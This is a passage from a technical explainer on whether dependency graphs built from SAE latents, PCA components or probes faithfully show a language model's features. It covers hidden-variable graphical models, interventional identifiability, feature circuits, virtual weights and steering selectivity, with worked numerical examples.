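For Gaussian variables, the best prediction of Y from S is a weighted sum βᵀS, with weights β = Var(S)⁻¹ Cov(S, Y). We can call β the regression direction of Y. A linear summary meets the condition if βᵀS can be calculated from it. More generally, if β_Y and β_Z are the regression directions of Y and Z on S, then

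Cov(Y, Z | s) = Cov(Y, Z | S) + Cov(β_YᵀS, β_ZᵀS | s)

The last term is the error that the reduction introduces. If s contains either prediction, that prediction no longer varies once s is known, and the term is zero. The covariance of Y and Z given s then equals their covariance given S, so the reduction neither creates nor removes an edge between them. (Outside the Gaussian case, it can still remove one. In the odd-and-even exercises, the second number doesn't help to predict whether the first is odd, but dropping it removes the dependence between the first number and the sum.)

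Keeping the wrong direction can be worse than keeping none. Suppose a and b are independent with variance 1, Y is a plus noise, and Z is b plus noise, with both noises independent and of variance 1. If the researcher drops both a and b, Y and Z are correctly found to be independent. If the researcher keeps a + b, the partial correlation between Y and Z given that sum is −1/3, because when the sum is fixed, b must fall as a rises.

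The condition rarely holds exactly, but researchers can bound the false dependence that appears when it fails. Let f_Y be the share of Y's residual variance, after regression on s, that the rest of S can explain, and define f_Z in the same way. If Y and Z are independent given S, the size of their partial correlation given s is at most √(f_Y f_Z). For shares of 4% and 9%, the bound is 0.06. In the example with a + b, both shares are 1/3, and the partial correlation reaches the bound of 1/3.

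Researchers can estimate these shares by fitting two regressions per feature, one on s and one on all of S, and comparing them on held-out text. S has to consist of other measured variables. If Y is a linear readout of an activation and S is the whole activation, S predicts Y perfectly, so f_Y is 1 unless s also predicts Y perfectly.

### Many pairs at once

A map has to preserve the relations between many pairs of features, and a summary that works for one pair may fail for another. In the a + 2b example, add two more features that each equal 2a − b plus independent noise of variance 1. Keeping a + 2b preserves the relation in every pair that includes Y or Z. But a + 2b contains no information about 2a − b, so the two new features have a partial correlation of 0.83 given a + 2b, although they are independent given a and b. Preserving the relations in all the pairs requires keeping both a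 + 2b and 2a − b, which have as many dimensions as the original a and b.

The general case follows from the Gaussian density in the discussion of dropped variables. If O is the set of features on the map and H is the set left off it, the only term that involves both is x_Oᵀ K_OH x_H, so the features on the map depend on the others only through K_OH x_H, a list of one weighted sum for each feature on the map. Conditioning on these sums gives exactly K_OO, the part of the full graph that the map is meant to show.

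A map of 100 latents from an SAE with 16,000 therefore needs at most 100 extra numbers per token, instead of the values of the other 15,900 latents. Fewer are enough if the latents on the map have similar patterns of links to the latents left out. PCA would find the right sums only by chance, because it ignores these links.

For Gaussian variables, researchers can obtain the weights by regressing each of the 100 latents on all the others, which takes 100 large regressions instead of 16,000. So a map can show only a few features as long as the calculation conditions on many more. SAE latents are far from Gaussian, so this method would preserve their partial correlations but not necessarily their conditional independence. The method also can't account for features that have no latent.

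### Estimating the effect of hidden variables

If nobody has measured the hidden variables, researchers can try to infer their combined effect. Dropping them subtracts from K_OO a correction whose rank is at most their number. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate the two parts together. If Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, G the estimate of K_OO and L the estimate of the correction, their method minimises

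tr((G − L)Σ̂) − log det(G − L) + λ(γ‖G‖₁ + tr L)

where G − L must be a valid precision matrix and L can't have negative eigenvalues. The first two terms measure how badly the model fits the data. ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of G's entries, and penalising it favours graphs with few edges. tr L is the sum of L's eigenvalues, and penalising it favours a low rank. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalties and γ the balance between them. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

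Different pairs of G and L can have the same difference, so a good fit doesn't guarantee the right pair. To rule this out, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use two quantities, μ and ξ. The quantity μ is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the true sparse matrix, and ξ measures how concentrated the hidden variables' effects are. It is 1 if an effect is concentrated on a single observed variable, and it can be as low as about √(h/p) if h hidden variables have effects spread over all p observed ones. The two parts are locally identifiable if μξ is below 1/2, but the proof that the method finds them requires stricter conditions.

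If each of 100 features has two neighbours, each row has three nonzero entries, including the diagonal. Even if the hidden variables' effects are perfectly spread across the features, the bound then allows only about two hidden variables. The bound is probably stricter than necessary. In simulations with 36 observed variables in a ring, the method recovered the correct graph with two or three hidden variables, given enough samples. But each hidden variable was linked to 80% of the observed ones, which is the most favourable situation for the method.

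No method of this kind can work without further assumptions when there are nearly as many hidden variables as observed ones. Any precision matrix M for p variables can be written as G − L, where G is the identity matrix multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of M. G then has no edges. L has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is at most p − 1, so it is a valid correction for p − 1 hidden variables. For example, 99 hidden variables can explain any correlations among 100 latents with no edges between the latents. A map that leaves out 15,900 latents is far beyond this point. The method would still return a graph, but the penalties would largely determine which edges it contained.

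### Objections and later limits

When the method appeared, Wainwright objected that it needs a number of samples proportional to p. Without hidden variables, a number proportional to d log p can be enough, where d is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. He also pointed out that the theory doesn't cover non-Gaussian variables, which would include SAE latents. Ren and Zhou (2012), in another *Discussion* of the paper, found one of its main conditions difficult to check in practice and proposed an alternative that can detect weaker edges.

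In a third *Discussion*, Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012) reanalysed the share returns of 84 companies using a variant that fixes the number of hidden variables. Their graph had 136 edges, and 77 of these were also among the 135 in the original graph. When they refitted the model to 2,000 random resamples of the data, only 28 edges appeared in more than half of the resamples, and 25 of those were in the original graph. Allowing for hidden variables may have removed many false edges, but most of the remaining edges were still uncertain with only 216 months of data.

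In *Rejoinder*, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) replied that estimating the hidden part accurately does require a number of samples proportional to p, although fewer might be enough to recover only the graph. They noted that Ren and Zhou's alternative assumes that the hidden effects become negligible as the sample grows. They also argued that methods that learn the graph one variable at a time are "ill-suited" to hidden variables, because low rank is a property of the whole matrix. This criticism applies to the LASSO maps of SAE latents, which fit a separate regression for each latent. Whether Chandrasekaran et al.'s own conditions are necessary remained open.

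Regressing something out before drawing the graph creates a further complication. Peng and Shen (2026), in *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models*, show that conditioning on a weighted sum of the observed variables adds a low-rank term to the precision matrix, whereas dropping a variable subtracts one. The original method doesn't allow for an added term. The average signal that brain researchers often regress out is one such sum, and removing it is known to produce negative correlations. With ten independent features of equal variance, regressing out their average gives every pair a correlation of −0.11.

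Peng and Shen's version allows the correction to have both positive and negative parts. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of p/ν² samples to count the parts of each sign correctly, where ν is the size of the correction's smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Their guarantee of exact recovery requires the number of samples to grow with p². Collecting that many samples may be feasible for a language model, since p² is 10,000 for 100 latents and 256 million for 16,000, though the true requirement could be many times larger. The assumption that the correction has low rank is harder to satisfy.

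### Which conditions hold for each method?

The table below lists the main conditions for a faithful map. A condition is "testable" if researchers could use suitable data to check whether it holds, even if it probably doesn't.

| Condition | PCA components | SAE latents | Probe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node has a known meaning | Testable | Testable | Met by construction |
| Each node measures only that feature | Testable with labels | Testable with labels | Testable with labels |
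| The covariance matrix has an inverse | Met by construction | Testable | Testable |
| Measured variables left off the map add no predictive information | Testable | Testable | Testable |
| No unmeasured feature affects several nodes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hidden effects are few and widely spread | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zero partial correlation means conditional independence | Testable | Testable | Testable |

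PCA meets the condition on the covariance matrix as long as each kept component has some variance, but the graph over the components is always empty. The condition fails when features are rebuilt from fewer components than there are features, and when probes have more linear readouts than there are dimensions.

The last condition often fails for SAE latents, as in the earlier example of two latents that are active only when two others are both active. Researchers can look for such failures by checking whether a nonlinear model predicts one latent from another after accounting for the rest. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence of independence, because no test can detect every kind of dependence.

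The two unknown rows are the most serious for all three methods. The following checks can reveal some violations of these conditions, but can't prove there are none.

### Changing the size of the reduction

One check is to repeat the analysis with more components and see which edges persist. For the earlier example of twelve months, the pseudo-inverse gives the partial correlations below, with the true values in the last row.

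| Components kept | Variance explained | Neighbouring months | Opposite months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | −0.89 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 82% | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| 7 | 89% | −0.28 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 94% | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| 11 | 98% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 100% | 0.45 | 0 |

If a researcher counted every partial correlation above 0.15 in absolute value as an edge, the false edge between opposite months would persist until the last component was included, while the real edges would disappear at nine components. The researcher would therefore also need to compare signs and sizes. The false edge changes sign at every step until it disappears, while the real ones move steadily towards their true value. An edge that keeps its sign and size as components are added is less likely to result from the truncation, though it could still be due to a feature that the activations don't contain.

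With SAEs, researchers can vary the size of the dictionary. For example, the created edge between units and imperatives disappears once a larger dictionary includes a recipe latent, which also shows which variable was missing.

Matching latents between dictionaries is unreliable, so it is better to keep the two original latents and add those from the larger dictionary only as conditioning variables. It is also better to leave out any new latents that duplicate or split either original, because conditioning on them could remove a real edge. If an edge survives, none of the added latents accounts for it linearly, but the feature responsible may be missing from every dictionary or lie in earlier tokens.

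### Adding the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error may contain features that the SAE missed, so researchers can add its main components to the conditioning variables. In the created-edge example, A and B have a correlation of 0.33 when their common cause H is missing. Suppose the SAE misses H completely and reconstructs A at 90% of its strength, so that one component of the error equals H plus a tenth of A. Conditioning on this component changes the correlation to −0.05, which removes most of the false edge.

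The check can also create edges. If no feature is missing and one component of the error is a tenth of A plus a tenth of B, conditioning on that component fixes the sum of A and B, so their partial correlation is −1 even if they are independent. An edge that vanishes when the error is included may be due to a missing feature, but a new negative edge may come from imperfect reconstruction.

Researchers should add only a few components of the error. If they condition on the whole error vector and all but two of the latents, the values of those two latents are the only unknowns left in the activation. Each other active latent then gives a linear equation in the two values, so two such latents are usually enough to determine both. Two latents whose values are already determined count as conditionally independent, so under the strict definition of a dependency graph, almost all the edges would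 disappear, including the real ones.

If an edge remains after adding a few components of the error, the linear effects of those components don't explain it. The edge could still come from the rest of the error, nonlinear effects, or a missing feature that hedging has mixed into the latents.

### Planting a known graph

The most direct check is to create artificial activations from features with a known graph. Researchers can generate the features, add up their directions, train an SAE or probes on the result, and count how many edges were created or lost. They can also add the artificial features to real activations, which makes the interference more realistic, but then they would know the true graph only for the artificial features.

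The planted graph should contain the structures that cause trouble, including chains, common causes, common effects and features that occur only with a more general one. Some hidden variables should have only two or three strong links, since the simulations by Chandrasekaran and colleagues used only widely spread effects. Researchers should also vary the share of features they leave off the map, because a method that works when 5% are missing may fail when 95% are.

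If a method can't recover a graph planted in artificial data that are no harder than real data, there is little reason to trust its map of a real model. Success shows that the method can work on features with similar sparsity, correlations and geometry, but a language model's features may not have these properties.

Researchers can run a related test on real activations by hiding a latent they have already measured. If the recipe latent explains the link between units and imperatives, they can remove it and check whether a method for hidden variables still omits the edge between them. Repeating this for many latents would show how well the method works when features the SAE has found are hidden. The method could do worse on features the SAE has missed, which may be rarer or may not correspond to single directions.

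## Can interventions on the model settle what the statistics cannot?

Planting a known graph tests a method, but it doesn't show whether a particular edge in a real model is correct. Interventions can provide more evidence. Statisticians have proved that enough interventions on hidden variables can reveal the graph between them. Interpretability researchers usually change an activation while the model runs instead, which tests how the activation affects later computation rather than how the hidden variables depend on each other.

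### What Gaussian data leave open

In an earlier example, rotating two independent variables with variances 4 and 1 by 45 degrees gave a pair with a correlation of 0.6. Rotating them by 15 degrees gives a correlation of magnitude 0.35. If the original variables are Gaussian and form the two entries of an activation, the model's features could be any of these pairs. Each choice predicts the same distribution of activations, because the mean and covariance matrix completely determine a Gaussian, so collecting activations from more text can't help to choose between them.

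Assuming that the features are independent doesn't identify them either. With Gaussian data, once both entries have variance 1, every rotation gives two independent features. With non-Gaussian data, independent component analysis can often find the right directions, but it assumes that the features are independent, so its dependency graph has no edges.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one feature affects another. Z₂ has variance 1, and Z₁ equals −Z₂ plus independent noise N of variance 1, so Z₁ and Z₂ have a correlation of −0.71. The activation's entries are −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and 2Z₁ − Z₂. Substituting for Z₁ gives −2N + 4Z₂ and 2N − 3Z₂, so a researcher could just as well treat N and Z₂, which are independent, as the features. The same substitution works for any number of features in a linear system, so a graph with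 no edges between features always fits the covariances.

### Intervening on hidden variables

Reducing the variance of Z₂ from 1 to 1/4 changes the activations, but both accounts predict the same change. A "perfect" intervention on Z₁, which cuts the variable off from its causes, is more informative.

The activation's precision matrix is a sum of one term per feature, and each term depends only on how that feature arises from its causes. Intervening on a feature replaces its term. If the feature has no causes, the new term is a multiple of the old one, so the precision matrix changes by a matrix of rank 1. Cutting Z₁ off from its cause Z₂ changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank 2. A rank-2 change therefore rules out independent features, provided that the intervention acted on only one feature.

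Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention per feature, together with ordinary data, is enough to recover the features and their graph, and that fewer are not enough in the worst case. "Soft" interventions, which change how a feature depends on its causes without cutting it off from them, reveal which features are upstream of which, but not which links are direct. If A affects B and B affects C, soft interventions can't show whether A also affects C directly.

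More recent results need fewer or less precise interventions. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) allows each intervention to set several features to zero at once, without the researcher knowing which. For any two features, some intervention must affect the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse, so 17 suitable interventions could cover 16,000 features. The scale of the noise must also change by a different ratio for each feature. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the whole graph even from soft interventions on several variables, if the conditions are varied enough, but the recovered variables may still be mixed with some of their direct causes. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) describes a weaker result for soft interventions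 on unknown groups of variables, which leaves variables mixed with their ancestors.

The linear results of Squires and colleagues and of Lee, Jin and Aragam require at least as many activation entries as features, so they don't apply to a model with 16,000 features in 1,280 dimensions. The amount of data can also be a problem. In a test with parameters based on gene activity in lung cancer cells, Squires and colleagues recovered a model with ten interventions, but they used between 1 million and 100 million simulated samples.

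### What nonlinear effects reveal

Another, practical objection to all these methods is that they require interventions on variables that nobody has measured. Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, therefore ask what observational data alone can show if each feature is a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. They still assume that the activation is a linear mixture of the features.

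Suppose B = f(A) + noise of variance σ². The logarithm of the joint density contains the term −(B − f(A))²/(2σ²). Its second derivative with respect to B is always −1/σ², but its second derivative with respect to A varies if f is nonlinear. A direction with a constant second derivative therefore contains only features that affect no others, such as B. The method separates out these features and repeats the search on the rest. If f is linear, both second derivatives are constant, so the method cannot separate A from B.

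This recovers each feature only as a mixture with others at the same level or further upstream. Suppose A affects both B and C, but B and C don't affect each other. The method can isolate A, but B and C may remain mixed with each other and with A. It can then remove A's influence, which leaves mixtures of the noise in B and the noise in C. No method can separate these further, because rotating two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance gives another independent pair.

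The method also needs accurate second derivatives. In a simulated chain of four features, exact derivatives gave a correlation of at least 0.999 between the recovered and true noise. When Welch and colleagues estimated the derivatives from data, the correlation was only 0.36–0.45, and increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not clearly improve it.

### What an intervention on a network measures

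Interpretability researchers can set an activation to any value and observe the effect on later layers. Suppose a latent for units of measure in one layer correlates with a latent for imperatives in a later layer because recipes often contain both units and imperatives. If changing the units latent doesn't change the imperatives latent, the correlation doesn't come from the model computing the later latent from the earlier one. But the experiment doesn't show why units and imperatives occur together in the text. To study that, researchers would have to edit the passages or condition on the right features.

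In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used method for running such experiments on SAE latents. They first write each activation as the sum of its active latents' contributions, an offset and the reconstruction error. They treat the error as a separate node, so the rewritten model still computes exactly what the original did.

They then choose a pair of prompts and a number that summarises the model's behaviour. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the number could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a latent is the change in this number when the model reads the first prompt with the latent set to its value on the second. When there is no second prompt, they set the latent to zero.

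Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients because testing every latent separately would have taken too many runs. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient at the latent's original value by the change in the latent. It can miss an effect that has a threshold. Suppose the output equals the amount by which a latent exceeds 1, and the latent goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at 0 is 0. Using the average gradient over ten points between the two values gives the correct answer but takes more computation. Marks and colleagues used this average because the simple estimate was too low in some early parts of the model. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a cutoff and applied a similar procedure to the edges.

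To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. Explaining even half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison favours the SAE circuits, because each error node counts as one node but is a whole vector. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance, so an important part of these circuits has no interpretation. The circuits they examined node by node, for agreement across a relative clause, explained only 21% of performance.

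The latents were still useful for changing behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, the Pythia version identified the profession correctly 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. After they switched off 55 latents that a human judge had marked as irrelevant to the task, accuracy on profession rose to 88% and the match with gender fell to 54%. Switching off 55 random latents had almost no effect.

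### Virtual weights

Edges can also come directly from the model's weights. If a later dictionary reads the sum of what earlier ones write, its inputs before the threshold are

h = W_enc W_dec z + W_enc e + constant

Here z contains the earlier latents, W_dec their directions, and e their reconstruction errors. W_enc contains the later dictionary's readouts. The product W_enc W_dec is a matrix of virtual weights, one for each pair of an earlier and a later latent. If the virtual weight is 0.5, an earlier latent with strength 4 adds 2 to the later latent's input. That input also includes a readout of e, so the virtual weights don't fully explain it.

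jacobcd52, in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, describes what happens when a replacement for the model leaves out this error term. Each layer receives a slightly wrong input and passes a worse one to the next, so the errors compound. Keeping only the large weights causes a further problem, because many weak connections can add up to a large effect.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each virtual weight by the earlier latent's activation on one prompt. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so that the links between latents become linear. It also fixes the attention patterns, so its graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why.

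On its own, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Adding the errors back makes the match exact for the prompt under study, but the correction guarantees this, so the match isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations.

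### Two graphs over the same latents

A graph of virtual weights and a dependency graph can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose an earlier layer has latents a, b and g, where a and b are Gaussian with variance 1 and g responds only to German. A later latent is c = a + 2g + noise of variance 1. The table compares two English corpora, in which g is always zero. The partial correlations are computed among a, b and c.

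| | a–b | a–c | b–c | g–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus where a and b have a correlation of 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0 | no edge |
| Corpus where a and b are independent | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | no edge |
| Virtual weight | none | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The a–b edge depends on the corpus, and the model doesn't compute either latent from the other. The strongest virtual weight, from g to c, corresponds to no dependence in English text. Researchers need the partial correlations to predict which features occur together, and the weights to predict the effect of changing g.

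A real model can also have large weights that play no useful role. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight exists because many connections share the same small residual stream. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's outputs raised its loss by only 0.01 nats.

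A simpler filter would remove weights between latents that are never active together, but it would also remove real inhibition. If one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, even though the connection between them matters.

### Can features that look separate be steered separately?

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether changing one feature affects other concepts. They trained SAEs on 382,459 of the artificial sentences from the comparison of probes and SAEs described earlier, each labelled for four concepts. In the main experiment, the correlated pair was positive sentiment and science. The SAE latents looked well separated because most helped predict only one concept, though each concept was spread over several latents.

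For each value of a concept, such as "science" or "past tense", they chose the latent most strongly correlated with it and set that latent to five times its maximum activation in the training data. They added the original reconstruction error back, so that only the edit could change the result. A probe at the model's final layer measured the change in every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the total effect on the values of all the other concepts. The paper's revised version reports the following average scores.

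| SAE type | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between the activations of two sentences. Each score compares one intended value with seven to nine others. A score of 0.25 means that the average unrelated value moved about half as much as the intended one, and a score of 0.84 means that it moved about 15% as much. Some latents scored higher, up to 1.29. A stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently make steering less selective.

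They also steered two latents at once, and the result matched the sum of their separate effects almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). This is compatible with the low selectivity. If one latent raises science by 1 and positive sentiment by 0.5, and another raises science by 0.5 and positive sentiment by 1, their effects can add up exactly even though each latent changes both concepts.

The additivity may partly reflect how Mueller and colleagues measured it. A change to the residual stream carries through to the final layer by addition, and a linear probe there responds in proportion. The sparse shift autoencoders already work at the final layer, which makes additivity almost automatic for them. Mueller and colleagues point out that the ReLU SAEs deviated slightly, so exact additivity was not guaranteed for every type. The low selectivity matters more for dependency maps, because it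 shows that latents that look separate in the data can have overlapping effects.

### Edits that change too much or too little

An intervention on a latent tests a single feature only if the latent represents that feature alone. Suppose hedging has mixed a quarter of a missing feature H into the latent for A. Raising the latent by 4 then adds 4 units of A and 1 unit of H, so any effect could come from either. Absorption can hide an effect. If the "dog" latent is off for labradors because the "labrador" latent has absorbed the dog feature, setting the "dog" latent to zero on a text about labradors changes nothing, even if the model relies on the dog feature.

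Large edits cause another problem because most transformers rescale the activation before each layer processes it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 20. The new length is about 22.4, so after rescaling, all other features have about 45% of their former strength. The edit may therefore change other concepts even if the edited direction contains none of them.

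Using a value from another real prompt, as Marks and colleagues do, keeps the edited latent within its normal range. The edit may still produce a combination of features that never occurs in text, such as an active "labrador" feature without "dog". Researchers can detect some problems caused by the size of an edit by repeating it at several strengths and checking whether its effects persist when the edit is small. However, editing a latent that mixes two features changes both at any strength.
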